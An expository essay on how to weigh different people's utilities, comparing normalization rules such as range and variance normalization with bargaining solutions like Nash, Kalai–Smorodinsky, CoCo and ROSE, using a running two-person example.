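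The waste arises because Ann and Bo use different exchange rates. At the margin, Bo would gain 1 unit of utility if Ann spent another unit of her resources on him, and would lose only 1/3 if he moved a unit of his own resources to Ann's projects. Both could therefore gain if each spent slightly more on the other. Treutlein proves that when utilities are additively separable and the boundary of what each agent can achieve is smooth, agents reach the Pareto frontier if they all maximize the same weighted sum, with positive weights, but miss it if they maximize different ones. Where a boundary has a corner, the same point has the highest sum for a range of weights, so small disagreements about the weights may do no harm there.

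Agreement on weights is therefore valuable even if no particular weights are correct, much as drivers need to agree on a side of the road. Unlike most drivers, though, the parties have reason to care which option they agree on. In the resource example, any shared *λ* reaches the frontier, but only values between about 1.6 and 2.2 leave both Ann and Bo better off than if each had ignored the other. With *λ* = 1, Ann gets 14 and Bo only 2.

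### Weights that change with the evidence

So far Ann and Bo have agreed about the probabilities. Critch considers two players who build a machine to act for both of them but have different beliefs about the world. Each knows what the other believes, but neither sees that as a reason to change their mind.

Suppose the machine will choose between X and Y tomorrow, after checking the weather. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 80%, and Bo thinks it is 20%. Choosing by a fair coin would give Ann 5.5 and Bo 3.5 on average. Suppose the machine instead chooses X if it rains and Y if it stays dry. Ann then expects 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7, and Bo expects 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.4, so both prefer this plan to the coin. But with fixed weights of 3 for Ann and 5 for Bo, the weighted sum is 34 for both X and Y, so the machine would have no reason to choose the plan they both prefer.

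Critch proves that a Pareto optimal machine must judge how well an action serves each player by that player's own beliefs. It must also change the players' relative weights over time, in proportion to how well each player's beliefs predicted what the machine observed. If Ann and Bo start with equal weights, the ratio becomes 4 to 1 after rain, which multiplies Ann's weight by 0.8 and Bo's by 0.2. X then has the higher total, 34 to 17. After a dry day the weights are 1 to 4, and Y has the higher total, 23 to 16.

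The calculation resembles Bayesian updating, but it changes how much each player's utility counts. Bo's weight falls after rain even though his stake in the convention hasn't changed. This is reasonable as part of a deal that both players wanted in advance, but it would be strange if the weight were supposed to measure how much Bo's interests matter. When the players have the same beliefs, their weights stay fixed and Critch's result reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

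### Dividing by the range

These results still leave the starting weights open. Many authors have hoped to find them with a normalization, a rule that sets the zero and unit of each utility function so that the functions can simply be added. The simplest one sets everybody's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1:

normalized utility = (*u* − worst) / (best − worst).

Relative utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of these numbers. Ann's payoffs run from 0 to 8, so X gives her 1 and Y gives her 0.375. Bo's run from 0 to 5, so X gives him 0.4 and Y gives him 1. The sums are 1.4 for X and 1.375 for Y, so X ranks higher.

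Karni and Weymark derive this rule by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's premises. They measure how strongly someone prefers one gamble to another by the difference between the gambles' values on a probability scale. Y is worth as much to Ann as a 3/8 chance of her best outcome, so her preference for X over Y has a strength of 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. Bo's preference for Y over X has a strength of 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Under their axiom, if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent, the two gambles are equally good overall. By Harsanyi's theorem, the overall ranking is a weighted sum, so one person's gain cancels the other's equal loss only if both have the same weight. Applying this to every pair of people makes all the weights equal.

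This argument depends mostly on the measure of strength, as Karni and Weymark acknowledge. They call the measure a normative judgement and say that it treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they do not. Critics doubt that people all benefit equally from their best outcomes. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, recall an example from Luce and Raiffa in which a rich person and a poor person face small gambles over a dollar. Winning the dollar is the best outcome for both, so the rule counts it equally for each. Defenders of the rule reply that it is fair to treat the two as if they benefited equally, even if they do not.

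Another weakness is that only the two extremes affect the unit. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, show this with moral theories in place of people, since someone unsure which theory is true also has to put several utility functions on a common scale. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. She can save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. The range rule makes the lie as bad on the second theory as going from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony is on the first. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, and would have to even if her confidence in the second theory were 0.000001%.

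The same can happen with people. Someone who cares only about the colour of the office door gets as much weight on that question as a colleague gets on the difference between their own best and worst possible outcomes.

### Dividing by the spread

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to divide each utility function by its standard deviation, which measures how far its values typically lie from their average:

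normalized utility = *u* / *σ*, where *σ*² is the average of (*u* − mean)² over the options.

This is called variance normalization because it gives all the functions the same variance. The person who cares only about the door values every option at one extreme or the other, so *σ* is large compared with the range. If someone instead values most options similarly and only a few at the extremes, *σ* is smaller for the same range. Variance normalization therefore gives the first person less weight and the second more than the range rule does.

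They defend the rule with a principle of "equal say", which they make precise in two ways. The first is geometric. With two options, a utility function is a point whose coordinates are the values of the options. Functions that give both options the same value lie on the diagonal and don't affect how a sum ranks the options. The further a point is from the diagonal, the more say its function has. If X and Y are the only options, Ann's function is the point (8, 3), at a distance of 5/√2, or about 3.5, and Bo's is (2, 5), at a distance of 3/√2, or about 2.1. For any number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the function's values, so equal say means equal variance.

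That holds for ordinary straight-line distance. If distance is instead the largest difference along any one axis, the same argument supports the range rule. If it is the sum of the differences along all the axes, the argument supports another rule, based on average distance from the median. MacAskill and colleagues prefer ordinary distance because it treats all directions alike, but admit it is not obviously the right choice.

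The other argument comes from voting theory. Suppose we give one participant slightly more influence, knowing nothing about the others. If this extra influence should be equally likely to change the decision whoever receives it, the correct unit is the average gap between two randomly chosen options. But participants also care how much a changed decision improves things for them. If the expected improvement, measured in the normalized units, should be equal for everyone, only variance normalization works.

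*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, written by someone who worked with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord on these rules, gives a less favorable assessment. It reports that they found no rule clearly better than the others in every way, and that the range rule, though the "dumbest", had surprisingly good formal properties.

One of these properties concerns irrelevant information. Suppose that before choosing, an agent will learn whether a distant star's light is slightly red or slightly blue, which matters to nobody. A complete plan now includes a choice for each colour, so a randomly chosen plan averages over two separate choices and the plans' values vary less. If Ann cares more than Bo about this situation, her standard deviation shrinks by more than his, and her weight rises. The best and worst plans keep their values, so the range rule is unaffected. MacAskill and colleagues can avoid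 the problem by averaging the variance over the situations an agent might face, instead of taking it over complete plans, because two identical situations then count the same as one.

### Willingness to pay

Several of these rules can be understood as prices. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* imagines a player who can give up some utility to switch from one specified outcome to another. Dividing the player's utility function by the most that player would pay puts everyone on a common scale:

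normalized utility = *u* / (utility after the switch − utility before it).

If the switch is from having your worst enemy make all the decisions to making them yourself, the result is the range rule. If it starts from a random choice instead, the unit is the best value minus the average value. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* finds this version the most appealing, because an agent tries to get from a random outcome to the best one, whereas it is unclear why the worst possible outcome should matter. If the switch is from the worse to the better of two random options, the expected payment is the average gap from the voting argument. Variance normalization does not fit this scheme, because it depends on squares of utilities.

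A reader asked what paying in utility could mean. Another replied that it means accepting a loss somewhere else, and that people often express such losses in dollars. One commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed a different rule based on dollars, which is to choose units so that an extra dollar is worth the same to everybody. The argument for this rule is that most decisions make small changes to people's lives, so the trade-offs should also come from small changes rather than from outcomes that nobody will ever face.

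But the value of an extra dollar depends on how many dollars someone already has. If ten dollars are worth 1 unit of utility to Ann, she would pay \$50 to have X instead of Y. If Bo is richer and ten dollars are worth only half a unit to him, he would pay \$60 for Y, so Y wins. If Bo were as poor as Ann, he would pay only \$30, and X would win. The dollar rule gives more weight to the rich and enormous weight to anyone who hardly cares about money. The same commenter suggested using a broad basket of resources instead of dollars, and later concluded that the rule looked sensible for learning what someone values but not for weighing moral theories.

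Fleurbaey and Zuber remove the advantage of the rich by setting units so that an extra bit of consumption would have the same value for each person if they were at the poverty line. If everyone is averse to risk, an extra dollar is then worth more to any person below the line than to any person above it. They argue that the range rule treats risk aversion less sensibly. In one version, which sets utility at the poverty line to 1, a very risk-averse person just below the line can have a weaker claim than a less risk-averse person just above it. To use Fleurbaey and Zuber's rule, someone has to decide where the poverty line is. The rule also applies only where there is something like consumption to measure, so it can't be used for two colleagues choosing a file format unless they can also pay each other.

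### Adding an option nobody chooses

Suppose Ann and Bo also have a third convention, Z, which gives Ann 16 and Bo 0. Ann's utilities now run from 0 to 16, so the range rule halves her scaled scores for X and Y. X now gets 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, Y gets 0.1875 + 1, or about 1.19, and Z gets 1. Adding Z has switched the rule's choice from X to Y, even though Z isn't chosen and neither Ann nor Bo has changed their mind about X and Y. Kenneth Arrow raised an objection of this kind to the range rule in 1951.

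Other normalizations are vulnerable too, and some even depend on how often an option is listed. The table shows which convention wins under each of four rules, first with three equally weighted outcomes (both at X, both at Y, and a mismatch), and then with either a second copy of X or the new convention Z added.

| What each rule divides by | X, Y and mismatch | X listed twice | Z added |
|---|---|---|---|
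| **Best minus worst** | X | X | Y |
| **Best minus average** | X | X | Y |
| **Standard deviation** | X | Y | Y |
| **Average gap between two options** | X | Y | Y |

Listing X twice makes Y win under the last two rules, because Bo's values then bunch around 2, which shrinks his unit and raises his weight. If we instead leave out the mismatch, which nobody wants, all four rules give X and Y the same total, because with only two options each rule makes Ann's gain from X equal to Bo's gain from Y.

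MacAskill and colleagues reply that we should not set the units afresh for each decision. They show that doing so leads to cycles, in which a rule recommends A over B, B over C and C over A. With only two options, everyone who has a preference gets the same weight, so the majority decides. If three people rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Setting the units afresh also prevents any decision from mattering more to one person than to another.

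They would instead set the units once, using all the decisions someone might face, weighted by how likely each was before any evidence about the world. Adding Z to one choice then makes no difference, and neither does duplicating X if the two copies share X's probability. But this requires a prior probability for every option that could ever arise, and different people have different priors. MacAskill and colleagues accept that the rule would be hard to use and present it as a standard of correctness, not a procedure. The range rule may be impossible to calculate because, as Fleurbaey and Zuber point out, there is no best outcome if income has no upper limit and people always want more.

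Setting the units once avoids inconsistency between decisions, but someone still has to decide which options were possible. Bo gets more weight if Z was always possible than if it never was. A modeller who wants Y can therefore get it by adding options for Ann, just as they could by adding Cy as a player.

Bo can also influence the result by lying. If he claims that X is no better for him than a mismatch, the range rule gives X a total of 1 and Y a total of 1.375, so Y wins. The result under variance normalization changes too. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that each of these rules sometimes rewards lying, though variance normalization can resist it when agents don't know what the others want. Here Bo knew Ann's payoffs, so he knew which lie would work.

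### Whether there is anything to compare

If there were a fact about how Ann's gain from X compares with Bo's gain from Y, we could test normalizations against it. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether there is such a fact, and about whether Harsanyi's theorem needs one.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe three positions on the theorem. The philosopher John Broome argued that it assumes comparisons between people are possible. Richard Jeffrey thought that comparisons follow from it, since a fair overall ranking together with everybody's preferences determines the weights. Harsanyi, and more recently the philosopher Jacob Nebel, held that it neither assumes nor implies them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Nebel. Ann's weight converts her utility into overall value, Bo's weight does the same for Bo's utility, and the theorem adds the two overall values. It never adds Ann's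 good directly to Bo's, and they compare doing so to adding a length to a mass.

Harsanyi drew an analogy with probability. A rational person has to act as if they assigned probabilities to events, even without the evidence to do so objectively. Likewise, anyone whose overall ranking satisfies the premises acts as if they were comparing Ann's gains with Bo's. On this view, the weights show how a particular person makes the trade-off. But Karni and Weymark note that the weights do this only relative to the units we started with.

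Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised the related objection that the numbers in the theorem represent preferences over gambles and may not measure how well someone's life is going. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, reports their view that Harsanyi may have shown the overall good to be a sum of such numbers without justifying utilitarianism. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one with 10 and one with 0 have about 3.2. Maximizing total utility would favour the equal distribution, even though total well-being is the same in both cases. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Greaves suggests that it may be indeterminate what counts as twice as much well-being, in which case we can let preferences over gambles settle it.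 That would give each person's well-being a scale, but we would still have to relate one person's scale to another's.

Some ways of measuring well-being do not rely on gambles. The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth proposed counting the smallest noticeable increases in pleasure and treating them as equal for everyone. Others use surveys in which people rate their own happiness. Each method needs its own assumption about what is equal between people. Under Edgeworth's assumption, someone who notices finer differences gains more from the same rise in income, and so has a stronger claim to it.

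MacAskill and colleagues distinguish three possible purposes of a normalization. It might describe how strong people's preferences really are. It might deliberately depart from the real strengths, for example to stop one person with extremely strong preferences from dominating every decision. Or it might give people a fair way to decide together when there are no real strengths to discover. The argument from equal say fits the last two purposes much better than the first, and MacAskill and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether it bears on the first at all. If preferences do have real strengths, a rule that gives everyone an equal say will sometimes get them wrong.

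### Losing by joining

Treutlein objects to normalizations even as a fair way to decide together, because they may require someone to accept a loss. In his example, Player 1 chooses between an action that changes neither player's utility and one that lowers Player 1's utility by 1 and raises Player 2's by 3. Player 2 also has two actions, one of which is better for both players. If each does what is best for themselves, both get a utility of 0. The two utility functions have the same variance over the four possible outcomes, so variance normalization counts their units equally. Since −1 + 3 is more than 0, maximizing the normalized sum requires Player 1 to make the sacrifice and end up with −1, which is worse than the 0 Player 1 would get without cooperating.

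The problem also arises when both players could gain from cooperating, unlike in that example, where no deal could have helped player 1. Suppose the default gives both players 0, one deal gives them 1 each, another gives −1 to the first and 4 to the second, and a fourth outcome gives −4 and 0. The range rule gives the even deal a total of 1.25 and the lopsided one 1.6, so it picks the lopsided deal, as does variance normalization. The fourth outcome, which the players would never agree to, spreads out the first player's payoffs and so lowers that player's weight.

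Normalizations do not always fail this way. In the example with 10 and 5 units of resources, Ann's utility can range from 0 to 15 and Bo's from 0 to about 7.6, so under the range rule, one unit of Bo's utility counts as much as about 1.96 units of Ann's. This ratio lies within the interval where both gain. Treutlein leaves open when this happens in general.

The objection is more serious when the parties can refuse. An impartial adviser who ranks outcomes for Ann and Bo has no reason to promise that both will gain, and most public policies make someone worse off. Treutlein's agents, by contrast, cooperate only because each expects to benefit, so an agent that expects a loss will not take part. We could keep the normalized sum and exclude every outcome that leaves someone below the default. This would rule out the lopsided deal, but the even deal would win only because of the exclusion, since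 its normalized total is still lower.

Treutlein therefore reverses the procedure by first choosing a point on the Pareto frontier that everyone has reason to accept, then deriving the weights from the frontier's slope at that point. Where the frontier is smooth, the point determines the weights uniquely, up to a common factor, and everyone can maximize the same sum without first deciding how Ann's utility compares with Bo's.

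## Bargaining rules that set the weights themselves

If the outcome comes first and the weights follow from it, we need a rule for choosing the outcome, called a bargaining solution. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, reduced a negotiation to two inputs for such a rule, the feasible set and the disagreement point. The feasible set contains every combination of utilities the parties could reach by agreeing, including by lottery. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they don't agree. Either party can refuse a deal, so the usual solutions never leave anyone below their disagreement payoff.

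Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, distinguishes two ways to read such a rule. It can be a prediction of what self-interested negotiators will agree on, which is how Nash meant it, or a recommendation for an arbitrator to make. A rule may work well for one purpose and badly for the other.

### Three rules for Ann and Bo

Suppose Ann and Bo use a shared coin to choose convention X with probability *q* and Y otherwise. Ann then expects 3 + 5*q* and Bo expects 5 − 3*q*. If they fail to agree, they mismatch and each get 0.

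The Nash solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Here the product is (3 + 5*q*)(5 − 3*q*), which is largest when *q* is 8/15.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution starts from each party's aspiration, the most that party could get without pushing the other below their disagreement payoff. Ann's aspiration is 8 and Bo's is 5. The rule moves both parties the same fraction of the way from disagreement to aspiration, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Solving (3 + 5*q*)/8 = (5 − 3*q*)/5 gives *q* = 25/49, so each gets about 69% of their aspiration.

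The egalitarian solution gives both parties the same gain and makes it as large as possible. Setting 3 + 5*q* equal to 5 − 3*q* gives *q* = 1/4.

| Rule | Probability of X | Ann expects | Bo expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 8/15 | 5.67 | 3.40 |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky** | 25/49 | 5.55 | 3.47 |
| **Egalitarian** | 1/4 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Doubling Bo's numbers doesn't change the outcome under the first two rules. The Nash product doubles for every *q*, so the same *q* maximizes it, and Bo's aspiration doubles along with his payoffs. But the egalitarian rule now uses X with probability 7/11 instead of 1/4, and Bo ends up with only 3.09 in the old units. Larger numbers helped Bo when we added utilities, but they hurt him here because they make him look better off already. Of the three, only the egalitarian rule therefore needs a way to compare Ann's units with Bo's.

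### What each rule gives up

Nash derived his rule from four axioms, which Kıbrıs states as follows:

1. The chosen outcome is Pareto optimal.
2. If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get the same payoff.
3. Changing the zero or unit of anyone's utility function does not change the choice.
4. If some options disappear but the chosen outcome is still available, it remains the choice.

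Only the Nash solution satisfies all four axioms. To see why, suppose we divide Ann's utilities by 5.67 and Bo's by 3.40, so that the Nash solution becomes the point (1, 1). No feasible point then has a total above 2, because a small step from (1, 1) towards such a point would raise the product. We can therefore enlarge the feasible set to a symmetric one whose boundary is the line where the total is 2. The first two axioms select (1, 1) in that larger set. The fourth keeps this choice the same when we remove the added points, and the third keeps it the same when we return to the original units.

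The fourth axiom is the controversial one. Suppose X paid Bo 3 instead of 2 and still paid Ann 8. The Nash solution would then use X with probability 19/20, and Bo's expected payoff would fall from 3.40 to 3.10, even though the only change was an increase in his payoff from X.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that their rule is the only one that satisfies the first three axioms and a monotonicity axiom that replaces the fourth. The monotonicity axiom requires that a party not lose when the feasible set grows, provided the other party's aspiration stays the same. Under their rule, the improvement to X raises Bo's payoff from 3.47 to 3.78, and Ann gains too.

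In return, their rule violates Nash's fourth axiom. Suppose Ann and Bo can no longer use any coin that gives X a probability above 8/15. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome of 25/49 is still available, but Ann's aspiration has dropped from 8 to 5.67, so the rule now picks 20/63. Ann's payoff falls from 5.55 to 4.59, although she has lost only options that the rule had not chosen. This is reasonable if she could have offered to give up those options in return for something from Bo.

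The egalitarian rule avoids both problems. It never makes anyone worse off when the feasible set grows, and its choice among Ann and Bo's options is the same with or without the extreme coins. But it violates the third axiom. A rule of this kind can avoid comparing utilities or guarantee that new options never hurt anyone, but Ehud Kalai's characterization of the egalitarian rule implies that it can't do both.

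All three rules use people's preferences over gambles, and so depend on their attitudes to risk. In an example from Kıbrıs, a country that wants to join the European Union negotiates over its tariff on imports from the Union. If both sides are risk-neutral, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules each set the tariff at half its maximum. If the country is instead risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of the tariff, the Nash rule sets it at 1/3 of the maximum and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule at 0.38. The country wants a high tariff but gets a lower one because it is more afraid of ending up with nothing. This is plausible as a prediction, but an arbitrator would have trouble defending it.

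Using only the order in which people rank outcomes would remove the effect of risk attitudes, but rankings contain too little information for a satisfactory rule. Kıbrıs cites a result by Lloyd Shapley that, with two parties and infinitely many alternatives, every rule based on rankings alone either makes one party a dictator or always chooses disagreement.

Like the normalizations, these rules sometimes reward lying. If Bo again claims that X is no better for him than a mismatch, the Nash rule lowers the probability of X from 8/15 to 1/5, and Bo's true expected payoff rises from 3.40 to 4.40. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the same lie raises his payoff from 3.47 to 3.85.

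### Reading off the weights

For the Nash solution, the weights that follow from the chosen outcome are easy to calculate. Suppose Ann's gain over disagreement is *g* and Bo's is *h*, and consider a small change that gives Ann *s* more and Bo *t* more. The product *gh* changes by about *hs* + *gt*. At the maximum no feasible change makes this positive, so the outcome also maximizes *h* times Ann's utility plus *g* times Bo's. Dividing both weights by *gh* gives

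Ann's weight : Bo's weight = 1/*g* : 1/*h*.

The weights are inversely proportional to the gains. Gains of 5.67 and 3.40 give weights in the ratio 3 to 5, and with those weights every point between X and Y has the same weighted total. The Nash solution is the point where Ann and Bo each contribute 17 to that total.

Because Ann and Bo's frontier is straight, the other two rules also imply weights of 3 and 5. They differ only in which of the tied points they choose. On a curved frontier, different outcomes imply different weights. In the earlier example where Ann and Bo divide their resources between projects, the Nash solution gives Ann a gain of 1.31 and Bo a gain of 0.68, so Bo's weight is 1.92 times Ann's. The ratio is almost the same under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and is 2.03 under the egalitarian rule.

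Scott Garrabrant, whose cooperative oracles left open the choice among Pareto optimal outcomes, has defended the Nash product because it doesn't depend on the units used to measure each person's utility. Garrabrant imagines someone choosing from behind a veil of ignorance. They need a probability of being each person and a unit for each person's utility to maximize average utility. They need a zero point and a unit for each person to maximize the utility of whoever is worst off. Garrabrant sees some hope of finding the probabilities and zero points, but none of finding the units.

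The units in which each person's utility is measured do not affect which outcome maximizes the Nash product. Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the average logarithm of people's gains, and changing someone's unit only adds a constant to their logarithm. Garrabrant also proved that some choice of units always gives the Nash solution both the highest average utility and the highest minimum. In these units, everyone gains exactly 1 from the Nash solution. If another outcome had a higher average, a small move towards it would raise the average logarithm, which is already at its maximum. If another outcome had a higher minimum, everyone would gain more than 1, so its average would be higher too, which is impossible.

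This is an attractive compromise between adding utilities and protecting the worst off, but it does not justify its units, which are simply those in which the two approaches agree. It also leaves the probabilities open. Kıbrıs describes weighted Nash rules, which raise each party's gain to a power before multiplying. These rules satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry, so they too are unaffected by changes of unit. If Bo's power is twice Ann's, Ann gets 3.78 and Bo gets 4.53. Economists usually interpret the powers as bargaining strength, while Garrabrant interprets them as the probabilities of being each person. Under either interpretation, someone has to choose the powers, and counting Bo as two people is one way to double his.

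### What happens without a deal

Bargaining solutions depend on what each player would get if talks failed, while a weighted sum ranks outcomes the same way regardless. Suppose a mismatch pays Bo 1 instead of 0, perhaps because he can do some of his work alone. X and Y pay the same as before, but the product of the gains is now (3 + 5*q*)(4 − 3*q*), so the Nash solution uses X with probability 11/30. Ann gets 4.83 and Bo gets 3.90, which is more than he got before, because he now has less to lose if talks fail. The other two rules also move in his favour, with *q* falling to 5/11 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 1/8 under the egalitarian rule.

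Because each party can refuse, every listed player has a veto, which makes the jailer a problem again. If mutual defection is the disagreement point, any outcome that shortens the prisoners' total time leaves the jailer below its disagreement payoff. A bargaining solution that includes the jailer therefore cannot recommend cooperation, however little influence the jailer has. Someone must decide who counts as a player before these rules can set the weights.

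The disagreement point may also be open to choice. Ann and Bo could treat a mismatch as the result of failed talks, or expect to fall back on the equilibrium in which both randomize. In the second case, the Nash solution would use X about 51% of the time instead of 53%.

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations with threats. Each player first chooses a threat, which is the strategy they will use if talks fail. The payoffs from the two threats become the disagreement point, and the players then apply the Nash solution. If the threats would give Ann *d* and Bo *e*, her payoff from the deal is

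(34 + 3*d* − 5*e*)/6,

as long as this lies between 3 and 8. Ann therefore benefits from raising her own fallback payoff and from lowering Bo's. Her best threat is to insist on X, his is to insist on Y, and together these lead to a mismatch. The disagreement point is (0, 0) again, this time because each of them chose it strategically.

Now suppose Ann acquires a device that can lower Bo's utility by 2 without affecting her own. She threatens to insist on X and use the device if they don't agree, which makes the disagreement point (0, −2). The Nash solution now gives her 7.33 and Bo 2.40. If the device could lower Bo's utility by 2.8, she would get X for certain. Ann benefits without using the device, so a rule that responds to threats gives everyone a reason to build such a device.

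Treutlein shows that the Nash solution with threats can leave a player worse off than in a Nash equilibrium without bargaining, which makes the rule less appealing as a form of voluntary cooperation. He also asks which disagreement point is relevant for agents who never bargain, and suspects that threats should not matter for them because nobody makes any.

### Paying each other

So far the parties could choose only among the game's outcomes and lotteries over them. The problem becomes simpler if they can also pay each other and each values every extra dollar equally. Nash illustrates the difference with two people, Bill and Jack, who own a few household goods. Without money, under his solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, on scales that need not be comparable.

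If we read the same numbers as dollars, the best trade gives each good to whoever values it more. Jack gets the book, and Bill gets the pen, the toy and the knife. The total gain is \$18, up from 17 under barter, and all of it goes to Bill. He then pays Jack \$9, so each gains \$9. This leaves Bill worse off than under barter.

Payments have this effect because they make the frontier a straight line along which each dollar one person loses goes to the other. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions then all pick the same point, which maximizes the total in dollars and divides the gain over the disagreement point equally. If Ann and Bo's utilities are in dollars, they should both use X, and Ann should pay Bo \$3, so that each ends up with \$5.

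*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* uses a more extreme case, in which Alice and Bob divide 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for one cent, and Bob for \$10 million. Without payments, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give them 50 tokens each, so Alice receives 50 cents and Bob \$500 million. With payments, Bob takes every token and pays Alice \$500 million. The paper argues that the solution without payments overlooked feasible deals. Utilities scaled from 0 to 1 cannot show whether Bob cares more about the tokens than Alice does or just uses bigger numbers. But his willingness to buy her tokens at a price she accepts shows that they are worth more to him in dollars.

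One reader objected that an equal split ignores Bob's much greater ability to turn tokens into money. The reply was that Alice and Bob are equally necessary, since either can block the deal. The example assumes that Bob got his exchange rate by luck. If he had paid to develop it, he should recover his costs before they divide the rest. Another reader thought that a purely rational Alice should not expect more than \$1, the most she could get for the tokens on her own.

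Payments let us measure everyone's utility in the same unit, dollars, although a dollar may matter more to one person than to another. Payments also work only if people can afford what they want and can enforce the deal.

### Dividing a game into conflict and cooperation

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) extended this approach to two-player games in which the players can pay each other but no disagreement point is given. It splits each game into a cooperative part and a competitive part that add up to the original game. In the cooperative part, each player gets half the sum of the two original payoffs, so both want the same outcome. In the competitive part, each player gets half the difference between their own original payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A player's cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value is the highest payoff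 in the cooperative part plus the payoff that player can guarantee in the competitive part.

In their example, two hot-dog vendors can each go to an airport with 80 customers or a beach with 200. The first earns \$3 per customer and the second \$1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. Acting independently, both go to the beach and earn \$300 and \$100. Their highest combined earnings are \$680, when the first goes to the beach and the second to the airport. The cooperative part is worth half of this, \$340, to each vendor. In the competitive part, both go to the beach, which is worth \$100 to the first vendor and −\$100 to the second. Adding the two parts gives CoCo values of \$440 and \$240, so the first vendor goes to the beach, earns \$600 and pays the second \$160.

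For Ann and Bo, the competitive part is worth 0 to both, so they get \$5 each, as before. But if Ann has a device that can cost Bo \$4, the competitive part is worth \$2 to her and −\$2 to him. The CoCo values then become \$7 and \$3, so the problem with threats returns.

Kalai and Kalai proved that the CoCo value is the only one that satisfies a particular set of five axioms. Under one of these axioms, a player must not lose by gaining an extra strategy, which seems right for an arbitrator who wants people to reveal all their options. Diffractor argues that we should give up this axiom, and notes in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that under the CoCo value, someone who can inflict a harm that another person would pay \$1,000 to avoid can demand \$500 not to inflict it.

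The counterexample to the axiom is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If your car has no steering wheel, through no fault of yours, a sensible opponent will swerve. If someone then fits one, the opponent can reasonably ask you to swerve some of the time, so the extra option leaves you worse off. The same reasoning explains why we might pay to avoid a harm that someone cannot help causing, yet refuse to pay someone who could choose not to cause it.

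Diffractor's first alternative was to allow only correlated equilibria as fallback points. In a correlated equilibrium, the players share a random signal, and neither would want to change their own move given that signal. Nobody would then have to carry out a threat against their own interest. But a game can have many correlated equilibria, including every mixture of X and Y chosen with a shared coin. Ann and Bo would be back to their original problem, because they would have to agree on a fallback before they could agree on a deal.

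One commenter doubted that the fallback points behind the CoCo value were a mistake. An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance has good reason to include a harsh response to failed talks if this gets it a better deal. The commenter suggested using whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down as the fallback point, but acknowledged that this is hard to observe if the parties always agree.

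### Taking turns to move first

Diffractor's later proposal is the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. Chance decides which player goes first. The first player commits to a strategy, assuming that the second will respond in their own interest, and then offers the second player just enough to choose the response with the highest total payoff instead. The second player can propose the best outcome overall and keep whatever that adds to the total. Each player's ROSE value is their average payoff over the two orders.

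If Ann has the initiative, she commits to X. Bo's best response earns him \$2, which leaves \$8 of the \$10 total for her. If Bo has the initiative, he commits to Y, which would pay Ann \$3 and him \$5. They agree on X instead because it has the higher total, and Bo keeps his \$5, which leaves \$5 for Ann. The ROSE values are therefore \$6.50 for Ann and \$3.50 for Bo.

Ann's device does not change these figures. If she moves first and uses it, the total and Bo's best payoff both fall by \$4, so the difference between them, which she can take, stays the same. If Bo moves first, she has no reason to use it. Diffractor proved in general that being able to destroy other players' utility, whatever they do, does not change anyone's ROSE value. The value also maximizes the total and gives each player at least as much as they could guarantee alone.

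A player can still gain from threats that depend on what the other player does, for example by finding a version of a strategy that harms the other only if they refuse to give way. However severe the threatened harm, such a threat can get the player with the initiative at most the highest payoff they could get in the game without payments, and the other player has the initiative half the time. The CoCo value has no such limit, so the limit is an improvement, but Diffractor does not claim to have solved the problem of threats.

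Games with several players were harder. Diffractor's first version treated groups as single players and gave each member an average share of what they added. In one example, the players are the residents of a house and a bomb that will explode unless someone puts a dollar in it. The bomb gets 0 if it explodes and −1 otherwise. The first version gave the bomb slightly more than −1, so it did better by exploding. The final version puts all the players in a random order and guarantees the bomb at least 0.

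The CoCo and ROSE values can also apply without money if we treat welfare weights as exchange rates. We pick a point on the frontier, find its weights, and use them to convert everyone's utilities into an imaginary currency. The point is an equilibrium if the value of the resulting game, converted back into utilities, is that same point. With weights of 3 for Ann and 5 for Bo, the CoCo value gives each of them 17 units of currency, which converts back to the Nash solution of 5.67 and 3.40. Harsanyi reached the same general solution in 1963 by a different method.

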